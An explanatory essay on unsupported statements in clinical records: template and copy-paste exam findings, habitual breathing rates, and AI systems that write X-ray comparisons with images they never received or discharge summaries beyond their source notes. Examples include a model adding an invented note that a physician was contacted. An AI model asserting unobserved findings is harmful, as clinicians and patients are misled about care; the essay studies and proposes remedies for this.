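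In *Length and Redundancy of Outpatient Progress Notes Across a Decade*, Rule, Bedrick and colleagues (2021) traced the sources of text in an Oregon hospital's clinic notes using data from the record software. In 2018, templates supplied 55.9% of the average note, while clinicians copied 14.7% and typed only 29.4%. Rule and colleagues warn that templates can insert default findings that nobody observed. According to the Center for Health Journalism's *With electronic medical records, it's little wheat and a lot of chaff* (2017), normal heart sounds in a note may simply come from the "normal exam template".

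Copying matters more in hospital notes. *Characterizing the Source of Text in Electronic Health Record Progress Notes* (2017) reports an analysis of notes from the University of California, San Francisco. According to the American Medical Association's article *Copy, paste, repeat*, staff had typed only 18% of the text in these 23,630 notes, copied 46%, and imported 36% from sources such as laboratory results.

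Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia (2022) made the largest count, in *Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record*. They searched 104 million notes from the University of Pennsylvania's health system for runs of ten words that had already appeared in the same patient's record. These runs made up 50.1% of the text. The share grew from 33.0% in 2015 to 54.2% in 2020, and nearly half of the duplicated text came from a different author.

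Steinkamp and colleagues attribute the copying to the way notes are written and read, not to careless individuals. The software requires a new document every day from every author, and few readers have time to look through the old ones, so a doctor who wants an important fact to stay visible has to copy it into that day's note. Much of the copied text is harmless or useful. For example, a patient's penicillin allergy is still true on the fifth day.

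Copying yesterday's lung examination into today's note, however, implies that someone listened to the lungs again. Thielke, Hammond and Helbig, in *Copying and pasting of examinations within the electronic medical record*, searched 167,076 VA records for copied examinations. About 3% of the examinations were copied, but 25% of patients' charts contained at least one copied examination. Copying is therefore a smaller source of unsupported examinations than one might infer from the 50.1%.

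Copied errors can last for years. AHRQ PSNet's *Sloppy and Paste*, a case report from an American patient-safety agency, describes a man whose record listed a past pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung). An emergency physician traced the entry back nearly a decade to the letters "PE", which had originally stood for "physical examination". Somebody had probably pasted the letters under the man's medical history, and later notes repeated the mistake.

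Doctors had a financial reason to write more, because in 1995 CMS began to tie payment for a visit to what the note contained. Its rules listed the body systems that a doctor could document. In the study with actors, Weiner and colleagues compared the billing levels supported by each note and by the recording of the visit. The note justified a higher level in 21 cases and a lower one in four. Forty notes qualified for level 4, compared with 23 recordings.

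This pattern fits a billing motive but doesn't prove one, because a template inflates a note whether or not the doctor is thinking about payment. Berdahl and colleagues chose two hospitals partly to see whether local billing pressure made a difference, and each doctor behaved much the same at both. Medicare relaxed its documentation rules for clinic visits in 2019 and again in 2021, but the templates are still in use, and charts that contain examinations nobody did are still a complaint in a July commentary in Medical Economics (2026).

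Using human scribes did not help either. They assisted in 88 of the 180 emergency encounters. Observers confirmed 53.6% of the body systems documented as examined in those notes and 52.8% in the rest. All the scribes worked at one of the two hospitals, so the comparison is rough.

### Breathing rates of 18 and 20

Staff can write numbers out of habit, just as they can phrases, although a number looks like better evidence. Machines measure most other vital signs, but to measure a breathing rate properly, someone has to watch or listen to the patient's chest and count breaths for a minute, or for 30 seconds and double the result. *Improving Respiratory Rate Accuracy in the Hospital* reports that staff see counting as time-consuming and often estimate instead.

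Badawy, Nguyen and Clark (2017), in *Is everyone really breathing 20 times a minute?*, examined the records of 36,966 stays at six hospitals. On 75% of hospital days, the highest recorded breathing rate was 18 or 20 breaths a minute. Counting for half a minute and doubling explains why the numbers are even, but not why so many patients have the same two rates. Heart rates on admission, which a machine measures, were much closer to a bell curve.

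If staff were counting breaths, the recorded rates should vary more as patients get sicker. Badawy and colleagues looked at 1,318 patients on the day before they moved to intensive care. The standard deviation of their highest breathing rates was 24% of the mean, compared with 26% for all patients on the day of admission. Among those with respiratory failure it was 25%, and their median rate was still 20 breaths per minute.

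The researchers had no independent measurement of anyone's breathing, so they cannot say which values were wrong. The records still have some value. Staff did write down high rates for some patients, and Badawy and colleagues cite an earlier study in which each additional recorded breath per minute predicted intensive care or death, even within the normal range. An estimate of 20 may be good enough to convey that a patient looked comfortable, but "20" then just means "normal", and a reader who takes it for a count will be misled.

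A model that copies "respiratory rate 20" from the chart into a progress note is faithful to its source. But if a nurse estimated the rate from the doorway, the note reports a count that nobody made, and checking it against the chart would not reveal this.

### What a model learns from such records

A language model trained on clinical notes learns from text that already differs in places from what observers saw. In the emergency study, 33 notes on patients with abdominal or genitourinary complaints documented an ear, nose and throat examination, but observers had seen only six of those examinations. A model trained on those notes would learn how often such notes mention the examination, but could not learn which six observers had confirmed.

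Copying makes this worse. If a doctor examines a patient once and copies the findings into the next nine daily notes, the training data contain ten records of one examination. A developer can delete repeated passages before training but still can't tell which of the remaining examinations took place. Developers who train a scribe on transcripts paired with doctors' finished notes have the same problem. If a note contains a lung examination that neither happened nor came up in the conversation, the model learns from the pair to add one.

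This is an inference from how training works, since none of these researchers trained a model. It also explains only part of the problem, because even accurate training notes contain nothing about the next patient.

Given what the observers found, AI notes should be compared with the notes that doctors actually write. A reviewer who requires an observation behind every finding will fail most AI notes, but would also have failed most of the residents' notes. Doctor-written discharge summaries contain unsupported statements too. Some later studies score human and AI notes side by side.

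Comparing unsupported observations in doctors' own notes and AI-drafted notes would need an observer at the same visits and one counting rule for both kinds of note. The rule matters because counting a single phrase differently raised the figure from 38.5% to 54.2%. The comparison would also need to count unsupported observations in the AI draft before and after the doctor edits it, because only the edited version enters the record.

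### Are AI notes any worse?

Given these figures, an AI scribe vendor could reasonably argue that the scribe's notes are no worse than doctors' own. But unlike a model, a doctor who signs a template was in the room, can answer questions about the visit and can correct the note from memory.

Doctors often leave important points out of their notes, and sometimes record them wrongly, even when they were present for the conversation. *Lost in transcription* (Treloar, Ting and colleagues, 2025) compared the conversations in 135 filmed surgical ward rounds at two Australian hospitals with notes by interns who were there. The interns recorded 67.6% of the major points correctly, omitted 28.3% and got 4.1% wrong. When one patient said, "I still feel nauseous", the intern wrote "Denies nausea or vomiting". The share of major points recorded correctly ranged from 35.5% to 88.9% across interns.

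Doctors' memories are also limited. The VA clinicians in the 2024 study could finish a note up to 24 hours after the visit, and the resident in the *Ricciardi* case could not remember who had told him about the cannula. An AI scribe that keeps its transcript provides a better record of what people said aloud. In the interview *How Often Does Doctor's Note Match What Happens in Exam Room?*, Berdahl suggests that an accurate transcript could be much more valuable to patients than the current system. A transcript would have settled the question of the nausea, but not whether anyone had looked in a patient's throat.

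The reply also leaves out that the doctor who signs an AI scribe's note was in the room too, and knows as much about the visit as a doctor signing a template. The accuracy of either note then depends on whether the doctor catches the unsupported lines. A template inserts the same lines every time, so a careful doctor can learn where to look. A model's draft varies from patient to patient and mixes invented findings with details from the conversation, which plausibly makes the invented ones harder to notice. With either tool, being present at the morning visit does little to help the doctor catch an unsupported "no acute events overnight".

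The pattern in the residents' notes is the strongest reason to think AI notes may be worse. The residents' unsupported findings were mostly about parts of the body that had little to do with the complaint, because the doctors chose what to examine and let the template fill in the rest. A model doesn't choose what to examine, so its unsupported findings may concern the complaint itself. If a doctor presses on a painful abdomen without speaking, an AI scribe working from the audio may write "soft, non-tender". A resident's note might also contain one unsupported finding, but about the throat instead of the painful abdomen.

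## Chest X-ray reports that compare with an image the model never saw

Invented comparisons in chest X-ray reports are easier to detect than invented examinations in an AI scribe's notes. If researchers give a model a single image and its report includes "no interval change", they know the model had no earlier image to compare it with. They call this a *prior-comparison hallucination*, a statement in a generated report about an earlier examination that the model did not receive.

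If a model writes "cardiac size is unchanged" without having seen an earlier X-ray, the statement is an unsupported observation, even if the hospital's archive holds an earlier X-ray on which the patient's heart looks the same. The word "unchanged" presupposes an earlier image, so a reader has little reason to ask whether the model had one. The phrase also doesn't tell the reader whether the heart is enlarged, as Banerjee, Zhou and colleagues (2024) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization for Suppressing Hallucinated Prior Exams in Radiology Report Generation*.

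### Comparisons in radiologists' own reports

Most research on this problem uses MIMIC-CXR, a public collection of 377,110 chest X-ray images and their radiologists' reports from Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. In *Improving Radiology Report Generation Systems by Removing Hallucinated References to Non-existent Priors*, Ramesh, Chi and Rajpurkar (2022) searched the reports for 18 keywords that radiologists use when they compare images, and found at least one in 76.3% of reports. "Unchanged" appeared in 28.5%, "prior" in 24.8% and "stable" in 19.0%.

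The most common keyword was "change", which appeared in 46.2% of reports. Ramesh and colleagues warn that it does not always refer to an earlier image. For example, "degenerative changes in the spine" describes wear that a radiologist can see on one X-ray. The share of reports with a real comparison is therefore probably somewhat below 76.3%.

Radiologists normally view a patient's previous image next to the new one, and more than 67% of the patients in MIMIC-CXR had several examinations (Aranya and Desai, 2026, *TRACE*). When a developer trains a model on each report with only the new image, the report still contains comparisons such as "unchanged", but the input lacks the earlier image that justified them.

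### Why training favours "unchanged"

Let x be the model's input, in this case one X-ray. Let e be the evidence that the radiologist had and the model lacks: what the earlier image showed, or the knowledge that there was none. Let y be the wording of the report. Among all reports on X-rays that look like x, a given wording appears with probability

p(y | x) = Σₑ p(e | x) × p(y | x, e).

The formula averages the probability of the wording over every possible state of the missing evidence, weighting each state by how common it is among similar patients, so the result is based on other people's evidence.

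Training leads the model to this average. Kang, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Structured Radiology Report Generation with Rich Clinical Context*, give the usual training objective for such models, which is to minimise

(1/T) Σₜ −log p(yₜ | x, y₁, … , yₜ₋₁),

where T is the number of tokens in the radiologist's report. The model pays a penalty for each token, and the penalty is large if it gave a low probability to the token that the radiologist actually wrote.

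Suppose that radiologists write "unchanged" in a share p of the reports on similar images, and that the model gives the word a probability of q. The average penalty for this choice is

−p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q),

which is smallest when q equals p. The model does best by matching the frequency in the training reports.

In an example with invented numbers, 60% of patients whose X-rays look like this one had an earlier X-ray, and the radiologist wrote "unchanged" about the heart in half of those cases. The other 40% had none, and nobody wrote "unchanged" about them. The word therefore appears in 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0 = 30% of cases, and the model learns to give it that probability. A more cautious model that gave it 1% would have an average penalty of 1.39 instead of 0.61 (with natural logarithms), and further training would push the probability up towards 30%.

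For a patient who has never had an X-ray before, the probability of a comparison with an earlier image should be zero. The model still gives 30%, because her image looks like those of patients who have had earlier X-rays. More training data of the same kind would only make the 30% estimate more precise. Some images contain clues. For example, wires in the breastbone from a heart operation make it very likely that the patient has had earlier X-rays, but they don't show what the heart looked like in those X-rays.

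The software then has to choose a wording. Suppose the model gives the following probabilities for the heart, which are also invented:

| Wording | Probability |
|---|---|
| "unchanged" | 30% |
| "normal in size" | 25% |
| "mildly enlarged" | 20% |
| "at the upper limit of normal" | 15% |
| "enlarged" | 10% |

If the software picks at random in these proportions, about 30 of 100 such patients get "unchanged", as many as in the radiologists' reports, though often not the same patients. If it always picks the most likely wording, all 100 get "unchanged", including the 40 who never had an earlier X-ray. Researchers often choose this second method, called greedy decoding, because it gives the same report every time, and Kang and colleagues used it for that reason. Greedy decoding can also hide the problem, because "unchanged" would never appear if "normal in size" had a probability of 31% and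 "unchanged" stayed at 30%.

The model's task is to predict what a radiologist wrote, and "unchanged" is a good prediction even when the model has no basis for saying so about the patient, so training rewards the phrase. The same problem occurs wherever whoever wrote a training document knew more than the model's input contains, as with discharge summaries that include information missing from the notes supplied to the model.

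### Deleting the comparisons from the training data

One remedy is to remove the comparisons from radiologists' reports before a model learns from them. Ramesh and colleagues edited 103 reports by hand and used them to train and test a small language model that marks each word to keep or remove. They then ran it on all 226,759 reports in their version of MIMIC-CXR. Keywords referring to earlier examinations fell from 259,376 to 82,074, or by 68%. That figure is approximate because some of the paper's counts conflict. In one place Ramesh and colleagues count 65,037 reports containing "unchanged", but in another they count only 30,915 uses of the word.

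The editing works well for some sentences. A sentence about large pleural effusions (fluid around the lungs) that had decreased since the previous image became "There are large bilateral pleural effusions." But "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours are unchanged" became "The cardiomediastinal and hilar contours", which has no verb. An editor can't repair this from the text, because the radiologist never wrote what the outline of the heart looked like. For the test reports, a radiologist and two medical students replaced phrases such as "heart size is stable" with descriptions of the heart's current state.

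Ramesh and colleagues then retrained a system that searches existing reports for the text that best matches the new image, instead of composing its own sentences. When such a system outputs "unchanged", it is repeating what a radiologist wrote about another patient, for whom it may well have been correct.

After retraining on the edited reports, the system's best score for similarity to the test reports rose slightly, from 0.229 to 0.235. This is weak evidence that the remedy works, because the experts had also removed comparisons from the test reports. A system that wrote fewer comparisons would score higher even if it read the images no better. The paper shows examples of cleaner output, but it counts comparisons only in the training data, not in the system's reports.

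Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) raise a more serious objection in *Suppressing Prior-Comparison Hallucinations in Radiology Report Generation via Semantically Decoupled Latent Steering*. A model trained only on edited reports loses the ability to write comparisons, so it can't report that a pneumonia has worsened even when a hospital supplies both images. This objection is strongest for hospital patients, who often have a chest X-ray so that their doctors can see what has changed. Developers would also have to repeat the expensive retraining for every new model.

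### Training on pairs of reports

Banerjee and colleagues took a model already trained on MIMIC-CXR in the usual way and trained it further to avoid comparisons with earlier examinations. The model combined an image encoder with Llama 2, a language model from 2023. Before this further training, its reports contained an average of 1.34 lines referring to earlier examinations.

The researchers trained the model with *direct preference optimization*, which uses pairs of answers to the same input, one preferred and one not. The less desirable answers were 19,806 original reports with comparisons. GPT-4 made the preferred versions by editing each report line by line. It kept lines without a comparison, removed the comparison from lines that also described the current image ("Consolidation has worsened" became "Consolidation is present"), and deleted lines that contained only a comparison, such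 as "Cardiac size is unchanged".

Let w be the preferred report, l the other one, π the model in training and π₀ a frozen copy of the original model. The loss for one pair is

L = −log σ( β [log π(w | x) − log π₀(w | x)] − β [log π(l | x) − log π₀(l | x)] ),

where σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β, set here to 0.1, controls how strongly the model responds. At the start, the two models are identical, so both brackets are zero and the loss is log 2, or 0.69. If training raises the log-probability of the preferred report by 5 and lowers that of the other by 5, the loss falls to 0.31. The model therefore improves by moving probability from the original report to the edited one.

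The ordinary loss treats every line alike, which is a crude way to remove one phrase because most lines in the rejected report are correct and also appear in the preferred one. Banerjee and colleagues therefore tried a weighted version that multiplies the log-probabilities of lines unrelated to comparisons by a number γ between 0 and 1. Setting γ = 1 gives the ordinary loss, and setting γ = 0 counts only the lines that differ between the two reports.

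Researchers tested the models on 1,383 studies and counted lines containing any of 43 word fragments, such as "unchanged", "since" and "worse". A radiologist or radiology resident also checked the reports on 33 of the studies for errors that could affect treatment.

| Model | Lines with comparisons per report | Reports with at least one | Reports with a major error (33 studies) |
|---|---|---|---|
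| Original model | 1.34 | 51.6% | 64% |
| Ordinary training on edited reports | 1.28 | 56.0% | 61% |
| Preference training, γ = 1 | 0.42 | 27.4% | 64% |
| Preference training, γ = 0.5 | 0.28 | 20.9% | 85% |
| Preference training, γ = 0 | 0.39 | 25.2% | 70% |

Preference training reduced the number of such lines by a factor of 3.2 to 4.8. The word count is a reasonable measure, though it runs a little high. It matched the expert's count for 135 of 165 reports and exceeded it for 22. The setting that removed the most comparisons also had the most major errors. With 33 studies, the difference between 64% and 85% is only about seven reports, but one of the two automatic accuracy measures also fell significantly for this setting when the researchers scored its output against the original reports.

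Ordinary training on the edited reports hardly helped, and Banerjee and colleagues conclude that better data alone cannot solve the problem. But their figures suggest that training hardly helped because many references remained in the data. GPT-4 removed only about 60% of them. It rewrote one comparison as "Findings show increased opacity", where "increased" is still a comparison. After editing, the 19,806 training reports still contained 23,169 lines with references, or 1.17 per report. A model trained on these reports produced 1.28 per report, about what one would expect if models match the frequencies in their training data. The experiment therefore doesn't show what training on clean data would do.

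Preference training is less affected by incomplete editing because it learns from the difference between the two reports. If GPT-4 overlooked a comparison, the line appears in both versions and has little effect on which one the model learns to prefer. The lines that GPT-4 did change all train the model to avoid comparisons.

### Steering the model while it writes

Li and colleagues changed the model's computation while it was writing, without changing its weights. As a model processes text, each layer produces a list of numbers, its *activations*. *Activation steering* adds a fixed list of numbers, a vector, to the activations to make some kinds of output less likely. A hospital could turn the steering on for a patient with one image and off for a patient with two, so the model could still compare the two images.

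To find the vector, the researchers took pairs of reports on the same image, with and without references to earlier examinations, and recorded how the activations differed. The main direction of these differences, which is the simplest choice of vector, also contains medical content because comparison language tends to occur with particular diseases. In one test, subtracting it left the comparisons almost unchanged and reduced the model's agreement with radiologists on 14 standard labels from 0.224 to 0.172.

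The researchers therefore had a language model sort the findings into groups such as "improved", "worsened" and "unchanged". They took the main direction within each group, made these directions perpendicular to one another and averaged them. The idea is that the groups differ in medical content but share the language of comparison, so the average should mostly keep the language. The software then replaces each activation h with

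h′ = ‖h‖ × normalise( h / ‖h‖ + λv ),

where v is the vector and λ is a negative number that sets the strength. The activation changes direction but keeps its length ‖h‖.

For BiomedGPT, a medical model that reads images and text, a classifier's score for references to earlier examinations fell from 0.2373 to 0.1889. Agreement with radiologists on the 14 labels rose from 0.224 to 0.321. Li and colleagues present these results as proof that suppressing comparisons doesn't have to reduce accuracy.

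Their other measurements are less encouraging. The share of words belonging to comparison phrases barely changed, from 0.0081 to 0.0079, and sentences with such phrases fell from 0.22 to 0.16 per report. The same kind of vector made the classifier's score worse on a second, simpler model. Steering had no effect on a third model, LLaVA-Med, but its reports contained almost no comparison phrases before steering, so there was little to suppress. Li and colleagues instead attribute the lack of effect to the way LLaVA-Med combines images with text.

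The paper's examples also show that steering changes more than comparisons. In one, the unsteered model described pleural effusions as "large, unchanged", and the steered model called them "small". This was an improvement, since the radiologist had also written "small". But a report with no invented comparisons can still miss the most important finding. Neither version mentioned the radiologist's first finding, free air in the abdomen, which is a possible emergency.

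Li and colleagues also looked at how heavily the model weighted different parts of the image for particular words. For "endotracheal", which refers to a breathing tube, the weights were concentrated on the windpipe. For "unchanged" and "stable", they were spread over the background and medical devices. This fits the explanation that these words come from radiologists' usual phrasing and not from the image. However, a few selected pictures are weak evidence, and such weights do not always show what caused a word.

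### Supplying the earlier image

All these methods suppress the phrase. The formula suggests a more natural remedy: giving the model the missing evidence. If e is part of the input, the model no longer has to average over its possible values. It can learn to write "unchanged" when a patient's images match and to leave the word out when there is no earlier image.

Kang and colleagues built a training set on this principle from MIMIC-CXR and a second public collection. The model receives the current X-ray, other views from the same examination, the reason for the examination and the technique. The prompt also includes up to two earlier studies with their reports, but only if the patient has them. *Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* (2026) likewise includes a previous image and its findings in the prompt only when the patient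 has them.

To measure the effect on invented comparisons, Kang and colleagues trained MedGemma-4B, a small medical model from Google, once with this context and once without. They tested both versions on the current image alone and searched the reports for 33 expressions such as "new", "stable" and "worsened". The version trained with context had learned, to some extent, to write differently when there was nothing to compare. In the findings section, 10.7% of its reports contained at least one of the expressions, compared with 22.9% for the version trained without context. In the impression, the radiologist's short conclusion, the figures were 25.8% and 43.8%.

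A quarter of the impressions still contained such an expression. Some of these may be harmless, since "new" and "developing" do not always imply an earlier image. But the training data also contain comparisons with images that the model never receives. The paper reproduces a report that describes a collapsed lung as "new from prior exam". The radiologist evidently had an earlier study, but the data set does not include one. So when a prompt contains no earlier study, the radiologist may still have had one. In the invented example, if radiologists had an earlier image for 20% of the patients without one in the prompt, and wrote "unchanged" for half of those patients, the model would still give the word a probability of 10%.

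The text in the prompt can make this worse. A sample prompt in Kang and colleagues' paper lists "Prior imaging at an unspecified time" under the comparison heading. *CCD* (2025), a study of prompt-induced hallucinations, describes clinical text that mentions earlier X-rays and a side view when the model has only one frontal image. Such text indicates that the radiologist made a comparison but not what it showed. The model becomes more likely to write "unchanged" without having any more evidence for it.

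Giving a model other patients' reports can also do harm. They can show it how to phrase a finding, but they are not evidence that the current patient has it. In *When Retrieval Hurts* (2026), a general-purpose model wrote reports on 100 MIMIC-CXR studies using reports on similar-looking X-rays. With relevant reports, its score for clinical accuracy doubled from 0.201 to 0.402. But the rate of unsupported findings traceable to the borrowed reports rose from zero to 0.76, and to 0.98 when the borrowed reports did not match the patient's condition. Coincidence would explain a rate of only 0.18. The search matched images mainly by anatomy and by how staff had taken them, so for 24 of 28 normal X-rays it returned at least one report of an abnormality.

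### Models with both images that still answer "stable"

A model may not use the earlier image even when the right one is in its input. Aranya and Desai trained models on 79,202 pairs of consecutive X-rays from MIMIC-CXR. For each pair, the model had to write whether a finding had worsened, improved or remained stable. Their full model, TRACE, also had to give the coordinates of a box marking the place on the image. They call this *grounding*, a narrower sense of the word than the tie between a statement and its evidence.

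The researchers compared TRACE with two reduced versions on 22,553 test pairs. One version received only the current image. The other received both images, but its training texts contained no box coordinates.

| Version | Earlier image | Training with boxes | Correct answers | Text similarity (BLEU-4) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRACE | Yes | Yes | 48.0% | 0.260 |
| Current image only | No | Yes | 43.8% | 0.051 |
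| No boxes | Yes | No | 43.8% | 0.240 |

Both reduced versions answered "stable" for every pair, even though they had the images. They scored 43.8% because that was the share of stable pairs in the test data. In the training data the share was 52.2%, so always answering "stable" was safest for a model that had learned nothing about change from the images. That answer was wrong for 7,787 pairs in which the finding had got worse.

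The version without boxes also shows that wording reveals little about accuracy. Its text was almost as similar to the reference reports as TRACE's, with a score of 0.240 against 0.260. Its reports contained the expected sentences about the expected parts of the chest, but just under half of those sentences were true.

Aranya and Desai suggest that the boxes make the model use the same part of the chest in both images. That is plausible, but TRACE was right only 4.2 percentage points more often than a program that always prints "stable". It correctly identified 37.5% of the findings that had worsened and 26.3% of those that had improved, and its "stable" answers were right about half the time. Two earlier systems built only to classify changes reached 46.8% and 49.3% on the same kind of data.

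Part of the difficulty may come from the labels, which software extracted from radiologists' reports. The choice of language model also made a large difference. When Aranya and Desai replaced Vicuna-7B with Mistral-7B, a model of similar size, TRACE recognised 73.6% of the worsened findings but only 15.7% of the stable ones, and total accuracy fell to 45.0%. Neither version compares images reliably, so a developer can't assume that "stable" rests on a comparison just because the software had access to both images. Both language models date from 2023, and the results don't show what the largest current models could do with two images.

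### Five models in an emergency department

Most of these experiments used the same American data for training and testing. Lim, Lee and colleagues (2025) tested five finished models in *Comparative Evaluation of Generative AI Models for Chest Radiograph Report Generation*, using X-rays from 478 patients who came to the emergency department of Seoul National University Hospital with fever or respiratory symptoms. Each model received one frontal X-ray, with no clinical information and no earlier image. The researchers excluded patients whose radiologists had written comparisons with earlier images, so the human reports contained none.

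Three chest radiologists graded the reports without knowing who or what had written them. They counted as a hallucination anything that could not be derived from a single frontal X-ray, such as a comparison with an earlier image, a reference to a side view, the patient's history or an unsupported measurement. This definition covers more than comparisons with earlier images, but it excludes misreadings of the X-ray, such as reporting pneumonia where there was none.

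| Author of the report | Hallucination | Clear language | Serious, unacceptable miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologists | 0.1% | 78.1% | 13.9% |
| AIRead | 0.3% | 82.9% | 5.3% |
| MedGemma | 5.4% | 69.7% | 16.8% |
| Lingshu | 11.0% | 88.0% | 43.0% |
| MedVersa | 12.3% | 88.4% | 25.9% |
| MAIRA-2 | 17.4% | 78.4% | 24.5% |

Lingshu and MAIRA-2 both wrote comparisons with earlier images they had not been given. MAIRA-2 can take an earlier image and report as input, a feature its developers at Microsoft added partly to reduce hallucinations. Without that input, it had the highest hallucination rate of the five models. The test didn't measure how MAIRA-2 performs with an earlier image, but hospitals will also use such software for patients who have none.

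The graders rated Lingshu's language as clear more often than the radiologists', but Lingshu had by far the most serious misses and detected none of the nine collapsed lungs in the study. Readers who judged the reports by their clarity would therefore have trusted the wrong model.

AIRead, a commercial product, almost never hallucinated, which suggests that the problem is avoidable in practice. Its reports were short, with a median of 10 words, so they had less room for unsupported statements. But length can't be the whole explanation, because MedGemma's reports had a lower hallucination rate than MAIRA-2's despite being much longer (a median of 275 words versus 19). The study's two senior authors hold shares in AIRead's manufacturer, and one is its chief technical officer. According to the paper, a colleague without such ties controlled the data and the analysis. Confirmation from another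 hospital would still be valuable, especially as Korean radiologists write unusually brief reports (a median of five words here) and many of those in the study were covering extra shifts during a doctors' strike.

One invented statement was unrelated to any earlier image. Given only an X-ray of a 26-year-old man with chest pain and a collapsed lung, MedVersa described the collapse correctly but added a statement about communication with a physician, although it could not contact anyone. Radiologists phone or page colleagues about dangerous findings and record this in the report, so a model can learn that such a sentence often follows a description of a collapsed lung. If the treating doctor relied on this report, she would think someone had already passed on the warning.

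## Discharge summaries that say more than the record shows

When a patient leaves hospital, a doctor condenses the notes from the whole stay into a discharge summary for whoever takes over the patient's care. A model that drafts this summary has much more evidence than one that receives a single chest X-ray. But it lacks what the doctors knew and left out of the notes, and doctors include some of that knowledge in the summaries that developers train models on.

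### Dozens of notes, one account

The main part of a discharge summary is the *hospital course*, a narrative of what happened to the patient and why. In his Columbia University doctoral thesis, *Generating Faithful and Complete Hospital-Course Summaries from the Electronic Health Record*, Adams (2024) studied how a model could write it. For several experiments he used MIMIC-III, a public database of intensive-care records from the same Boston hospital as the X-rays in MIMIC-CXR. The average stay in his data has 29 notes containing 703 sentences in total. The doctor's hospital course has about 24 sentences and is roughly a twentieth as long as the notes.

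A model has to combine statements from different days and different authors, not just pick out the most important sentences. Clinicians write notes day by day, but they usually organise the hospital course by medical problem, with each illness next to its tests and drugs. In a second collection, from Columbia's own hospital, Adams found that even the most informative tenth of the notes covered just over half of the medical terms in the summary.

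Combining facts from a patient's notes creates its own errors. Adams, Zucker and Elhadad (2023), in *A Meta-Evaluation of Faithfulness Metrics for Long-Form Hospital-Course Summarization*, had clinicians check 29 model-written summaries of hospital stays by patients with HIV. The clinicians found mistakes in 18% of the diagnoses, treatments and actions in the summaries. A detail was wrong in 11%, an important detail was missing in 3%, and 4% did not appear in the notes at all. Wrong details often came from joining facts that did not belong together, such as a drug and the wrong reason for giving it. Every word of such a sentence can come from the notes even though the notes don't support the statement. The model's design dates from 2020, so the rates are out of date, but current models still have to combine facts in the same way.

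### Statements that appear in none of the notes

Adams also checked the doctors' summaries against the notes. Software extracted every diagnosis, drug, test, procedure and treatment from both, and counted a term as supported if the notes contained one with similar wording or the same medical code. In MIMIC-III, the doctors' summaries mentioned an average of 50 such terms, and 20 of them (40%) had no match in the notes.

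He then matched each summary sentence with the few sentences in the notes that most resembled it. A summary sentence counted as supported only if all its medical terms had a match and its overall similarity to the notes had a BERTScore of at least 0.75. BERTScore compares numerical representations of words, so it can detect a match even when the wording differs. Of about a million summary sentences, 59% did not count as supported.

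One sentence that failed said that a patient's right chest tube was removed "without complications". The closest source sentence, from an X-ray report, said only that the tube was gone. The two sentences had a high similarity score of 0.88, but the notes didn't mention whether there were complications. The doctor who wrote the summary may well have known that the procedure went smoothly, but a model trained on these notes and this summary learns to add "without complications" when a chest tube comes out.

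Adams lists several reasons for such gaps. A database may lack some of the notes, the event may have happened on the day of discharge, it may never have been documented, or it may appear only in a table of results. Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues (2025), in *VeriFact*, add that MIMIC-III has no notes from hospital units other than intensive care. If a patient spent two days in intensive care and a week on an ordinary ward, the doctor's summary covers nine days but the database has clinical notes for only two.

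The 59% therefore measures how often a training summary contains something that the model's input lacks, which is what matters for training. Doctors did not necessarily make up those sentences, and the hospital's full records may support some of them. Adams also points out that he did not have people check the result on a large scale, and that his software may have missed some support because it relied on similar wording.

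### Filtering or rewriting the training summaries

A model trained on such pairs of notes and summaries learns to use terms that aren't in the notes about as often as the doctors did, just as a model trained on X-ray reports learns how often to write "unchanged". Adams trained Longformer, a model built for long documents, on the doctors' original summaries. In its output, 36.8% of the medical terms had no match in the notes, close to the 40% in the doctors' summaries.

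A simple remedy is to drop the worst training examples. Adams removed summaries if too many of their words, or more than 10% of their medical terms, were missing from the notes. This halved the share of unmatched terms. But almost every summary contains some unsupported text, so a filter strict enough to remove it all would leave very little to train on.

His alternative was to rewrite the unsupported sentences. This required pairs of bad and good sentences to train on, so he took sentences that the notes did support and had a model damage them by deleting words and swapping in related medical terms. He then trained a second model to restore each original sentence from the damaged one and the matching passages in the notes. He ran this model on the 595,300 unsupported sentences, generated ten versions of each, and used software to choose the best.

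| Training summaries | Medical terms with no match in the notes | Supported terms from the doctor's summary that the model included | Sentences that follow from the notes, according to another model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 36.8% | 48.2% | 48.4% |
| Filtered | 18.4% | 46.9% | 61.6% |
| Rewritten, close to the notes' wording | 3.8% | 54.0% | 83.7% |
| Rewritten, in freer wording | 5.6% | 57.1% | 76.3% |

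Rewriting reduced unmatched terms far more than filtering did, and the summaries also covered more of what the doctors had included. Part of the reduction is expected, because the method that counts unmatched terms also chose which sentences to rewrite. A clinician who compared summaries of ten stays rated the rewritten version 3.5 out of 5 for consistency with the notes and the filtered version 3.2. The rewritten version scored lower than the original for coherence.

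The thesis's showcase example contains an error that matching terms cannot detect. The original sentence described a woman with a cough who received cough medicine. Since the notes did not mention the medicine, the model replaced the sentence with one stating that she had a cough and was on BiPAP, a breathing-support mask, when she arrived on the floor. The term "BiPAP" appears in the source passage, but according to that passage, staff had taken her off the mask before the transfer, and she spent the night on ordinary oxygen.

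### Unsupported words in instructions for patients

In *A Data-Centric Approach To Generate Faithful and High Quality Patient Summaries*, Hegselmann, Shen and colleagues (2024) had people check discharge instructions, the short, plain-language explanations that patients take home. The records were newer ones from the Boston hospital. They used only the hospital course as the source for each set of instructions, because annotators could not be expected to read every note.

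Two sixth-year medical students marked each word or phrase that was incorrect, contradicted the source, or had no support in it. They had eleven labels, nine of them for kinds of unsupported facts, such as a condition, a time or a location. They accepted general advice, such as taking medicines as prescribed. The students worked separately, then settled their differences by discussion.

Annotators marked 286 passages in 100 summaries by doctors and 114 in 100 summaries by models. Hegselmann and colleagues call all of these hallucinations, but only 15 of the 286 and seven of the 114 contradicted the source. The rest added information that the source did not contain. The most common label in both groups was for unsupported words that fitted no more specific category. In one example, a model wrote that a patient had "mild" pneumonia when the source did not give its severity. The word implies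 that somebody had assessed it.

The two totals do not show that doctors invent more than models, because the doctors had treated the patients and could use the whole record, while the students compared the doctors' text with a single section of it. Hegselmann and colleagues stress that such additions are common in practice and usually aren't errors. The annotation was also difficult, and both students had independently found only 59% of the passages marked in the models' summaries.

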